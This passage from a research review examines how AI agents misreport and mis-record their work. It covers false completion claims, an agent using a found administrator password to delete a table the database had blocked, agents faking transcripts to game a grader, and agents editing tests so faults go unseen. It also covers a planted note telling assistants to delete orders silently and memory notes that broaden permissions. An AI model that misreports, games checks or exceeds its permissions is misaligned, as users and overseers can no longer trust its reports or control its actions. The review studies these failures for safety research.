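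The wording of the instruction probably explains part of the result. Nakayashiki adapted it from ReasoningBank, a published system that stores lessons from past tasks. After a failure, the model is told to work out why the attempt failed, which presupposes that the attempt was flawed. Using one instruction after both successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 3.1%.

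Some of the lessons may have been reasonable. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson advised switching tools after an error, and the agent in the new session took this as a reason to start with the other tool. The study also included no memory item that only stated the failure, so some of the effect may come from the mention of the failure rather than the advice.

### How much of the work a final report mentions

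When an agent finishes a job, its user usually sees a short closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with logs of what the agents had done in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers. The software keeps the logs automatically, so the agent can't choose what they contain. On average, the closing message left out 90.6% of the agent's actions.

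This figure mostly reflects the length of the message. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim message would leave out at least 93% of the 59 actions, however candid it was.

Comparing sessions gives better evidence of whether the omissions favour the agent. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of unmentioned actions was about 1.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the number of actions and claims. This difference is too small to suggest that agents report much less when the work has gone badly. Agents may still omit failures in particular, but the measure cannot show this because it counts a failed command like any other action.

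The reports did favour the agent when it had departed from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading files and running commands, and compared the order of the steps. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the log more closely than the plan. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan. A user who had approved the plan could therefore think the agent had followed it.

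That pattern could also arise without any bias in the agent's favour, since a plan is a convenient outline for a summary. Some of it may be an artifact of the measurements, because the researchers used the same log to measure both how far the agent departed from its plan and how accurate its report was. However, adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely weakened the link. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their data do not show intent.

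They also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the language model they used as a judge accepted too many unsupported claims. In a sample of 99 claims, a human found no support in the log for 63, and the judge accepted 37 of those. One agent had written "All tests pass" although its log showed no test run. If a developer used a judge like this to score reports during training, many unsupported claims would earn reward.

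### Claims of work that agents did not do

Brevity can explain why an agent leaves something out of a report, but not why it reports something false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and used logs to check which files each agent had read. The files for each job fitted into every model's context window, so agents didn't have to skip any for lack of space. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

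Agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The prompt had asked them to report how they scoped the review, so the reports that didn't mention the gap left out information the user had requested. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%.

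Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, so they could compare each kind of report with what the agent had missed.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

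Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review had often missed defects. But agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claims were not concentrated in the worst reviews. Part of this difference comes from one task, checking mathematical proofs, where agents admitted gaps more often and defects were harder to find.

An agent that has seen nearly all of the text might claim a complete review because it has lost track of what it read. That is less plausible for agents that had seen less than a tenth of the text, yet they claimed a complete review about as often. Losing track is a better explanation when an agent delegates, because it may be repeating what its helpers told it. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review, the agents covered more files. In the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports misled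 the user, depending on the model.

The rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs largely by testing them on Claude Opus, and chose demanding ones because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. A language model decided which reports claimed a complete review, although the record of files read came directly from the logs.

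Smyth and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that training rewards the appearance of a finished job. Claiming to have read every file takes much less effort than reading them. If graders see only the final report and prefer confident ones, an agent that admits it did not read every file could get a lower score, as in DeChant's case. The experiment did not vary the reward, so it cannot test this explanation.

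### Reports after damage to a database

The most careful evidence on reports of actual harm comes from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them and the rules for judging them before collecting the data. Their agents ran on small open models and worked on practice databases for an invented shop. Some tasks invited mistakes, such as one that told the agent to remove everything the application didn't use, which could include the only backup of the orders. A program compared each database before and after the task, so the researchers could measure the damage without relying on the agent's account.

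The researchers predicted that agents would often fail to give a usable account of damage they had caused. They counted a run as a failure if the agent wrote no report, claimed nothing had changed, or named nothing it had changed. This happened in 172 of 739 damaging runs by the four main models, or 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.4% to 26.5%. The prediction failed because it required the whole interval to lie above 25%.

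Most of these failures were not attempts to hide anything. In 123 of the 172 runs, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its 15 turns. In the other 49, a program had flagged the report for omitting or denying the change. Kaya and colleagues reread these reports and found that 23 were accurate. The remaining 26 make up 4.2% of the 616 reports agents wrote after causing damage.

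The true share could be higher, because the researchers did not reread the reports that the program had passed. A report passed if it named something the agent had changed, even if it described the change wrongly. It is also unclear how many of the 26 reports reflect a tendency to hide errors. In one task, a planted note told automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders and not to mention it, so an agent that left the deletion out of its report could have been following the note.

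At least one agent disclosed a serious breach without being pressed. After the database blocked it from deleting a table, the agent found an administrator's password in the data, used it to delete the table, and said so plainly in its report.

These results concern models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones Smyth and colleagues tested. Even so, the missing reports suggest how an outcome reward could lead agents to not report their mistakes without favouring deception. If an agent has few turns left and its score depends only on the state of the database, it scores higher by using those turns on the task than by describing what it broke.

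### What developers have reported

AI companies describe some of this behaviour in system cards, their published reports on how they tested a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. The passages that Smyth and colleagues cite cover what agents tell users, not the notes that agents keep for themselves.

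METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more direct case of falsified records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues' account of METR's findings, some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents were trying to influence a grader, but an agent that relied on a falsified transcript for later work would be acting on false information.

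Smyth and colleagues also cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, a 2025 model, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by rewarding models for admitting when they could not complete a task. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. This doesn't show that the training failed, since the models might have done worse without it, and admitting that a task can't be done is different from admitting to skipping part of one that can.

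## Are user corrections and permissions recorded faithfully?

A correction has to replace something the agent has already recorded. For example, a client may move, and the user may tell the agent to send invoices to the new address. If the agent stores the new address without removing the old one or marking it as outdated, it may use either. The same problem arises when a user narrows or withdraws a permission, because an agent that misses the change still has a record allowing the action.

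A correction can also lower the reward an agent can expect from the work it was already doing. Suppose the agent has nearly finished a report on last year's sales when the user asks for this year's figures instead. If the grader checks only that the report is complete, the agent scores higher by losing the correction than by redoing the work. If the grader also checks that the figures are for the right year, the agent scores higher by keeping the correction. An outcome reward should therefore teach agents to lose corrections that would lower their score and keep those that would raise it.

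Training on users' approval should produce different errors. If users give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, the model might learn to record their opinions as facts. It would have little incentive to lose a correction, since users dislike repeating themselves.

### Does the new entry replace the old one?

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, on invented histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. In these histories, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches without asking first. The user accepts the proposal, ignores it, accepts it within limits or later revises it, depending on the version. The researchers ran each assistant on two models and examined what it had stored.

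| Assistant and model | Revised: old version remains | Revised: new version stored | Limited: stored proposals that keep the limit | Ignored: stored proposals recorded as confirmed or as facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 27% | 69% | 73% | 97% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 47% | 38% | 59% | 86% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 0% | 78% | 11% | 98% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 1% | 79% | 4% | 100% |

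Hermes often kept the old version after a revision. OpenJarvis almost never did, but it lost nearly all the limits. The same two models ran both assistants, so the difference probably comes from the software rather than the models' training. OpenJarvis extracts facts from one conversation turn at a time and has no explicit way to represent the scope of an arrangement.

Replacing a stored claim is harder when the agent has stored it more than once. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how one statement can become several records that a later correction fails to replace, so the old claim still appears in the agent's answers.

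An agent can also accept one correction and miss another in the same update. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent had recorded in its memory that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance, although it could see that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. Its next update corrected the room but not the pot, and a later update got the room wrong again. The evidence came from the agent's surroundings rather than from a user, but the agent had nothing to gain from either mistake.

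A record that overstates an agent's success can still lower its reward. *AMBER* (2026) describes an agent using MemAgent's overwriting memory that tried to empty a text field with a command the software rejects. The agent first recorded the error, then replaced that entry with a claim that the field had been cleared. It gave the invalid command eight times in all and took 24 steps to answer, while an agent that kept the error in its memory took 9. *AMBER* uses the example to promote a rival method, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are.

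Common memory tests include few corrections of the same fact. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), updates span at most two sessions in LongMemEval and at most three in PersonaMem. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a system can keep track of a preference that a user changes repeatedly over several months.

### When the agent has the correction but does not follow it

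An agent that repeats a corrected mistake may have lost the correction or may still have it in memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by checking what a memory system retrieved before the model answered. In one of its tasks, a user's preference changes during earlier conversations and the model must act on the current preference.

With Qwen3-8B, a small model, three memory systems failed in different ways. LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71% of cases, so the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly. A-Mem retrieved both the old and new preferences in 99% of cases, but the model answered only 24% of those correctly. With Mem0, the model was right in 53% of cases when only the new preference was retrieved and in 26% when both were, which suggests that leaving the old entry in place reduced accuracy.

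A better model can cope with reading both versions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, A-Mem's accuracy on the same task was 73%, close to the 78% the model scored with the full conversation. Keeping the old entry isn't necessarily a fault in the record, since a complete history of a preference includes what it used to be. Across all five tasks in the benchmark, 61–62% of Qwen3-8B's errors with these three systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

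In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied corrections that people had given to coding agents, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. From 32 long transcripts, they collected 142 cases where an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. They then built 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether an agent followed such preferences without a reminder in the task.

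On average, six models followed 31.6% of the preferences when they had no record of them, 42.5% when Mem0 retrieved past corrections, and 55.0% when the prompt contained a full list of rules. Because agents still broke 45% of the preferences with every rule in the prompt, better storage and retrieval could have prevented only a minority of the 57.5% they broke with Mem0. Zhou and colleagues found that some agents recognised a preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. The researchers chose the tasks from corrections that agents had already violated, so agents may break preferences less often in ordinary use.

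### Permissions that nobody gave

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests how well models keep track of who may do what. A writer model reads the history of an invented organisation in blocks and maintains a record of permissions. A reader model, which sees only that record and a request, then decides whether to carry out the request. A program that the models can't see tracks the true permissions. The researchers tested seven writers and two readers on purchasing, cybersecurity and financial trading.

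In one case, a manager lets an employee buy lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the company's purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments." This entry doesn't change the permission, but the writer adds refreshments to the record, and the reader approves an order for them.

Such errors were common when writers had to update a structured record block by block. Readers then carried out an average of 27.7% of unauthorised requests, compared with 0.8% when the writer saw the whole history at once. They carried out about 95% of legitimate requests either way. When the record wrongly permitted an action, readers took it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the record with a correct one, readers took the action in only 1 of 390 trials, so the faulty records caused the violations.

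Cerruti and colleagues traced the false permissions to two kinds of error. In purchasing and finance, most arose because writers treated messages without authority as new permissions. In a separate purchasing test, the record wrongly allowed 0.5% of unauthorised requests when no later message repeated an outdated permission, and 17.5% when two did. In cybersecurity, the main cause was that the software rejected writers' updates, for example because they were malformed, so withdrawn permissions stayed in the record.

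They also tested what happens when an agent's own log becomes part of its history. After each request, the software added a line stating what the reader had decided, and the writer updated the record before the next request. In the control, the writer started from the same record and made the same number of updates, but the notices it received had no content. Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. According to three judging models, nearly all the failures that entered through a log line happened because the writer mistook an order, a refusal or a referral to someone else for permission.

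These records are distortions, since a log line about an order is not permission to place one. Each one also looks self-serving, because it makes the agent's permissions appear wider than they were, but the overall effect did not serve the agent. By the third round, readers were carrying out 14.3 percentage points fewer legitimate requests than in the control, while the rate of unauthorised actions had risen by less than 3 points. In cybersecurity, the final records also contained fewer genuine permissions, an average of 4.4 compared with 5.8. Writers biased towards the agent's freedom to act should have kept those permissions. The researchers have not identified which log lines caused them to disappear.

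Chen and colleagues found a distortion that more clearly favours the agent. When Hermes or OpenJarvis stored an assistant's proposal that the user had ignored, it recorded the proposal as confirmed or as a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases. With Qwen3.8-Flash, turning memory on made Hermes 14 points more likely to carry out an ignored proposal and OpenJarvis 11 points more likely. It also reduced needless requests for confirmation by 24 and 12 points respectively, so a reward for completed tasks could favour such a memory.

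But the assistants may have missed the user's response. With Qwen3.8-Flash, OpenJarvis stored the same share of accepted and ignored proposals, 41%. Agreement is also hard to recognise in real conversations. In a sample of 395 proposals that chatbots had made to real users, Chen and colleagues found that users explicitly accepted 7%, went along with 41% without saying that they agreed, and ignored 24%. An agent would miss much of what users wanted if it recorded only explicit agreement, but it would record permissions that users never gave if it treated every silence as agreement.

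Even when a user gives permission, agents tend to record it too broadly. In the skip-confirmation tests from *The Memory Trap*, a judging model rated 93.0% of 599 notes by five Claude models as broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. In later high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions 66–81% of the time when it had such a note, and Opus 4.7 did so 35–58% of the time. Without memory, both did so less than 1% of the time.

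The notes do not account for all of the unsafe actions. When the two models received the original transcript instead of a note, they still took unsafe actions in 10–60% of the tasks, although the transcript showed exactly what the user had allowed. Notes judged to be broader also did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions. An auditor who read only the notes could therefore misjudge the danger.

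### Mistaken claims that agents save

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. An agent with a memory can carry it from one conversation into later ones. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks on sixteen models, using Hermes and OpenClaw.

In each task, a user makes a questionable claim during a five-turn conversation. The software then deletes the conversation but keeps any notes the agent wrote. In a new session, the agent answers three neutral questions. In one case, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a method that keeps everything. The agent saves this as the user's preference. When later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it tells the client to catalogue every item.

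The agent relied on the user's claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Reliance is the average of four measures, such as whether an answer sides with the user and whether it treats the claim as fact. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact. In 25.0%, it omitted the claim's source.

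The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% may exaggerate the effect of saving, because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to accept it again later. Differences between tasks cannot explain most of the gap, since it was still 28.4 points when runs of the same task were compared. But even runs of the same task can differ in how readily the agent accepts the claim. Half the tasks concern personal disputes from an online advice forum, where the most popular reply was treated as the correct view, so the user may not have been wrong in some of them.

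How the user presented a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. With Hermes, agents saved 74% of claims presented as a signed note, 57% of those presented as a procedure, and only 23% of those presented as an opinion. These rates suggest that agents save whatever looks like something to remember. If they saved claims mainly to please the user, they would have less reason to skip the user's opinions.

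Mao and colleagues then tested, on one model (MiniMax-M3), whether users could undo the damage. When the user retracted the claim in conversation, the share of later answers on the same subject that relied on it fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% with Hermes and from 37.9% to 35.1% with OpenClaw. Asking the agent to correct or delete the saved note worked better, reducing the shares to 30.3% and 31.6%.

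After two turns of such requests, about 75% of the saved claims were still in the notes. Yet across all tasks, reliance on the claims had fallen to 29.9% and 30.9%, slightly below the level in runs where the agent had never saved them. This may be because the agent kept the claims but added that they were wrong. If so, counting the remaining claims would overstate how often the correction failed.

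### Do the errors fit approval or task success?

We would expect some of these errors from approval-based training. Agents saved users' doubtful claims as facts and treated a request to skip one confirmation as a wish to skip them in general. *The Memory Trap* also reports that after users had shared painful news and asked for kindness, the models' notes made their later judgements more flattering. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 21% of pairs without these notes and in 55% with them.

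Other notes in the same study had the opposite effect. When users described being harmed by uncritical feedback, the models recorded a wish for rigour and later became too harsh. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A simple tendency to flatter cannot explain this. Approval-based training could still have contributed if it taught the models to give users what they ask for, and the models then applied one request to everything. But such training would not explain why agents keep outdated preferences or take a refusal as permission, since neither would please a user.

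Testing the prediction about outcome reward would require comparing corrections that lower the score with corrections that raise it. None of these experiments makes this comparison, but Zhou and colleagues provide a partial check by measuring both task scores and violations of users' corrections. They tested agents with Mem0 and agents with the researchers' own system, which turns corrections into rules and checks them as the agent works.

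| Model | Test | Violations with Mem0 | Violations with checked rules | Task score with Mem0 | Task score with checked rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ClawArena | 83.1% | 34.7% | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Travel planning | 53.6% | 13.6% | 57.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ClawArena | 93.0% | 39.2% | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Travel planning | 47.5% | 12.6% | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ClawArena | 96.1% | 68.8% | 72.7 | 72.9 |
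| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Travel planning | 33.8% | 14.5% | 54.6 | 53.4 |

Agents with the checked rules broke far fewer of the users' preferences, but their task scores barely changed. The small declines in travel planning are within the variation between simulated users. Most of these corrections therefore did not limit the scores agents could reach. Agents with Mem0 still violated them, so violation rates can be high even without an incentive to forget.

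Agents sometimes write notes that a reward for passing tests would reinforce. In another experiment from *The Memory Trap*, which involved no training on reward, agents kept notes while making ten legitimate repairs to outdated software tests. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code it checked, such as an access control, was broken. In 82% of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory.

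A simpler explanation fits the evidence better than either prediction: agents tend to keep what somebody said and lose who said it, whether anyone agreed, and when it applied. This loss widened the agent's permissions when an ignored proposal became an instruction, made the agent harsher when one complaint became a rule, and kept it from doing legitimate work when log lines were confused with permissions.

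## Does reward cause these losses, or does ordinary compression?

Agents lose rules when they summarise, and an agent trained on task success could get more reward by losing some of them. These facts don't show that reward caused the losses, because a summary of a long history has to leave out nearly everything, and a rule could disappear even if training never rewarded its loss.

Ordinary compression could lose a rule in at least four ways. The summary may be too short to hold the rule. The model may favour whatever it needs to continue the task, or give little weight to text from early in the history. It may also have learned patterns from summaries written by people, which tend to describe what happened and may not repeat standing instructions.

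### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the agent should lose | What should reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited space | All kinds of content at similar rates | A longer summary |
| Favouring what continues the task | Whatever the next steps don't need, including most prohibitions | A prompt that asks for rules |
| Weak attention to old text | Early text, whatever it says | Repeating the rule or moving it later |
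| Habits from human summaries | Whatever people usually leave out | Training on examples that include rules |
| Reward for the loss | Rules that lower the reward, and more of them after training than before | A different reward |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but only the last makes the loss depend on whether obeying the rule reduces the agent's reward. Under the other four, two rules with the same form, length and position should be kept about equally often if they are equally relevant to the work.

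A summary that favours information useful for continuing the task could even preserve a binding constraint. If a job involves shared files, a rule to ask before changing them affects what the agent should do next, which is a reason to include the rule in such a summary.

### Rules disappear without a reward for losing them

The clearest evidence that ordinary compression can cause these losses comes from software that shortens a history without judging its content. *Governance Decay* compared four methods of compacting a history whose oldest turn contained a rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of episodes when the software kept only the most recent turns, 36% when it summarised in a hierarchy and 26% when a language model wrote one ordinary summary. They never broke it when the software always kept the oldest turn. Keeping only recent turns produced the most violations, even though that method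 involves no training and no preference about rules.

Models that researchers only prompted to summarise also lose rules, so an agent doesn't need memory training to show the effect. This is some evidence against reward as the cause, but it cannot rule out that reward shaped the summaries earlier, because developers had already trained these models, often in ways that are not public. OpenAI has said that it trained one of its Codex models to work across compactions.

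Limited space explains part of the loss, since tighter word limits make rules disappear more often. It doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120b lost so many rules in the tests by Wang and colleagues. With Pi's prompt, the model's summaries of the longest histories averaged about 630 tokens, so adding a one-sentence rule would have made them only a few per cent longer. The model also kept rules more often when they came near the end of the history, although they took up no less space than earlier ones.

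In real coding sessions, summaries lost prohibitions and instructions about how to work far more often than feature requirements. If lack of space were the only cause, both kinds of content should be lost at similar rates. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes this case: a compactor that can't tell types of sentence apart summarises safety rules at the same rate as the text around them. The models that summarised the coding sessions must therefore have treated the two kinds of content differently.

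Weak attention to old text would explain why position matters, as would a reasonable inference that an old instruction no longer applies. Unfamiliar text is a less likely cause, because Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4% of rules even when summarising research histories it had produced itself.

Attention could fail when the agent writes the summary or later, when it acts on the summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested the later stage by giving agents the full context, a compacted version that kept their constraints, or a compacted version that omitted them. Agents violated the constraints in 87% of the tests where the summary omitted them and in none of the others, so inattention when acting did not cause the violations in these tests. The result does not explain why a model would omit the constraints from a summary, because the researchers chose what each version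 contained.

Inattention may also affect some rules more than others. *Governance Decay* cites a 2026 paper by Gamage, which found that as a conversation gets longer, agents increasingly break rules about what not to do but keep following rules about what to do. This happened without any compaction, and Gamage attributes it to diluted attention. If a model has the same weakness when it summarises, inattention could also contribute to the contrast between prohibitions and goals.

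*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests the more obvious explanation for that contrast: a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, whereas it needs constraints only "to continue correctly." The study's summarisation prompt encouraged this by telling the model to focus on information that would help continue the conversation, although it also told the model to include constraints that should persist.

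Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that specifically targeted side constraints. It improved both retention and compliance, but retention on chat histories stayed below 40%. Favouring task information may therefore be part of how these models summarise, and changing the instructions only partly overrides it.

Reward could have produced the same preference. An agent scores higher if it remembers what to build, but remembering a prohibition often doesn't raise its score and sometimes lowers it. We therefore can't use the contrast between goals and prohibitions to decide between the two explanations.

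Habits learned from human summaries could cause these losses, but this remains largely untested. Zhang and colleagues show that developers can teach summarising by example. In the corrected attempts they used to prepare AutoCompact for reinforcement learning, 53% of the examples taught the model what to put in a summary. But the original model rarely compacted its history, so the experiment shows little about what its summaries left out before it saw those examples.

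### Did cheating start before the rules disappeared?

If an agent breaks a rule before its first compaction, a summary that left out the rule can't have started the cheating. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports in its main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, but a table in its appendix shows that this was true mainly of one model.

| Model | Runs that broke a rule | First broke it before any compaction | First broke it after compaction, with the rule still in the summary | First broke it after compaction, with the rule missing | Unclear |
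|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

When Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it typically started within the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400, which is too early for lost rules to explain. The two GPT models usually started after a summary had dropped the rule, so in their case the loss may have contributed.

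The fact that a violation came after a summary omitted the rule doesn't show that the omission caused it. The GPT models dropped most of the rules at almost every compaction, so a violation late in a run would usually follow a summary without the rule even if the two were unrelated. When the researchers compared dropped rules with preserved ones, the difference in later violations was small enough to be due to chance.

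They also suggest that cheating could lead to omission, rather than the other way around. An agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it. This would produce a kind of self-serving record without any training on memory.

Two of the study's results suggest that cheating was not the main cause of the omissions. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated earliest but omitted the fewest rules. In 60 runs where the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction, the summaries still omitted the rule in question in 3,940 of 4,980 cases (79%). Cheating might still make an omission more likely within a particular run. A test of this would need to compare summaries by the same model, at the same stage of the same task, in runs with and without cheating.

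The same 60 runs allow a rough check on whether agents tend to omit the rules they are most tempted to break. All 26 violations after compaction involved the ban on internet access, so agents seem to have been most tempted to break that rule at that stage. Yet the ban was omitted about as often as the other rules. It was missing from 79% of summaries, compared with 77% for the rule against copying the original program and 82% for the requirement to write an original implementation. If temptation had caused the omissions, we would expect the ban to be missing most often.

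These figures look more like general loss than selective forgetting. But the check is weak, because nobody measured how much each rule lowered the agent's expected score. It also excludes runs where agents broke a rule early, and the other two rules may have mattered most in those runs.

The benchmark's score would have given an agent little reason to preserve any of the three rules. Across ProgramBench and a second benchmark, the ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of each task's average, however often the agent had compacted its history. When the researchers scored every run that broke a rule as zero, scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. Runs with more compactions are also longer and offer more chances to break a rule, so compaction may not have caused the fall. Even so, a developer who trained on the ordinary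 score would be using a reward that hardly reflects the increase in rule-breaking.

### Why comparing models does not settle the question

GPT-5.3-Codex omitted far more of the ProgramBench rules than Claude Opus 4.6 did. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the details of how they trained these models, so we can't tell whether reward caused the difference.

The models also differed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the two GPT models ran at medium. GPT-5.3-Codex is older and has a context window of 400,000 tokens, compared with about a million for the other two. The researchers suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that developers may have trained models with larger windows on more examples of continuing after compaction, but they could not separate these explanations.

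More openness from developers would help, but it would not be enough to identify the cause, because models from different companies differ in their data, size, instructions and many stages of training. Finding the effect of the reward would require comparing models that differ in their reward and little else.

### What is known from models trained on reward

Reward can shape what an agent writes only if the record affects how well the agent does later. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested whether notes have this effect in agents trained with reinforcement learning to save them in files. Just after an agent's first context replacement, the researchers split its run into copies that were identical except for the notes. One copy kept the agent's own notes, another got blank files, and a third got notes from a different task in the same environment.

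Replacing the agent's notes with blank ones reduced its success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points across four environments, and by 29.4 points in the environment with the largest drop. Replacing them with notes from the wrong task reduced it by 11.5 points on average. The content of the record therefore affects the reward, as the argument about incentives requires. However, because the experiment removed everything in the notes at once, it shows only that they were useful as a whole. They could still have included a rule that hindered the agent.

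Other results from trained agents concern information that helps with the task. In CompactionRL, outcome reward made the summaries longer and, according to a judging model, somewhat better. Li and colleagues report that 11.9% of the judge's scores were in the lowest range (0 to 2), compared with 22.2% for a model trained on reward without compaction. These scores do not separately measure how well the summaries preserve binding constraints.

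Outcome reward may also improve summaries slowly. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) argues, as Fei and colleagues do, that outcome reward gives noisy credit to any single summary. *RECAP* adds a reward for summaries that lead the agent to act as it would have with its full history. With a small model, the method raised success by 4.6 percentage points on a search benchmark and 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with training on task reward alone. Part of the gain may come from the method's separate training of the actions that follow a summary.

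If outcome reward is slow to teach useful summarising, it may also be slow to teach an agent to drop inconvenient rules. *RECAP* couldn't have revealed much about this, because the software kept the original task instructions in the context after every compaction. AutoCompact has the same limitation.

No published study appears to have measured how often an agent keeps binding constraints before and after memory training. The closest experiments either train an agent and measure how well it retains task information, or measure how well an agent retains constraints without training it.

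The nearest evidence about training and concealment comes from reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalising a model for visible signs of misconduct in this text could remove the signs while the misconduct continued. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, also warns that advanced agents may hide their intentions in long chains of reasoning to avoid detection.

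OpenAI's case is only an analogy for stored memory. The penalty depended on the text's content, so the model could avoid it by changing the text. A pure outcome reward is not calculated from the agent's notes. The closer parallel is DeChant's case of a grader that relies on the agent's own account.

A model that stops mentioning a plan in its reasoning may still be able to carry it out, because the task and the earlier messages remain in its context. But a memory record often replaces those messages, so leaving information out of the record can itself change what the model does.

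### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use rules that differ only in whether obeying them costs reward. Suppose one rule is "Ask before changing a configuration file" and the other is "Ask before changing a test file." They have almost the same wording and length, and the researchers could place them at the same point in each history. The experiment could then run as follows:

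1. The researchers build training tasks that need changes to both kinds of file equally often. Questions about configuration files get slow answers that use up the agent's time, while questions about test files get immediate ones. The rule about configuration files is then binding and the other is neutral.
2. Before training, the model summarises a fixed set of histories containing one rule or the other, and a judge checks whether each summary states the rule.
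3. The researchers train the model's write policy on outcome reward, using a frozen reader that obeys the rules it sees.
4. The trained model summarises the same fixed set of histories, and the judge checks them again without knowing which model wrote them.
5. The researchers repeat the experiment with the delays swapped, so that the rule about test files is binding. If the effect follows the delays, the choice of words can't explain it.

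The software must not keep the rules anywhere outside the summary, or the agent would gain nothing by omitting them. The histories are fixed because training can also change the timing of compaction, as it did in AutoCompact. The reader is frozen so that the agent can't keep the binding rule in the summary and learn to ignore it.

The researchers would also need to confirm that the binding rule lowers the reward. They could use the method from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, splitting each run in two just after compaction and deleting the rule from one copy of the summary. The rule is binding if the runs that keep it succeed less often than the runs without it.

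Suppose the results looked like this. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Kept before training | Kept after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85% | 90% | +5 points |
| Binding | 80% | 60% | −20 points |

The effect of reward is the difference between the two changes:

(60 − 80) − (90 − 85) = −25 percentage points.

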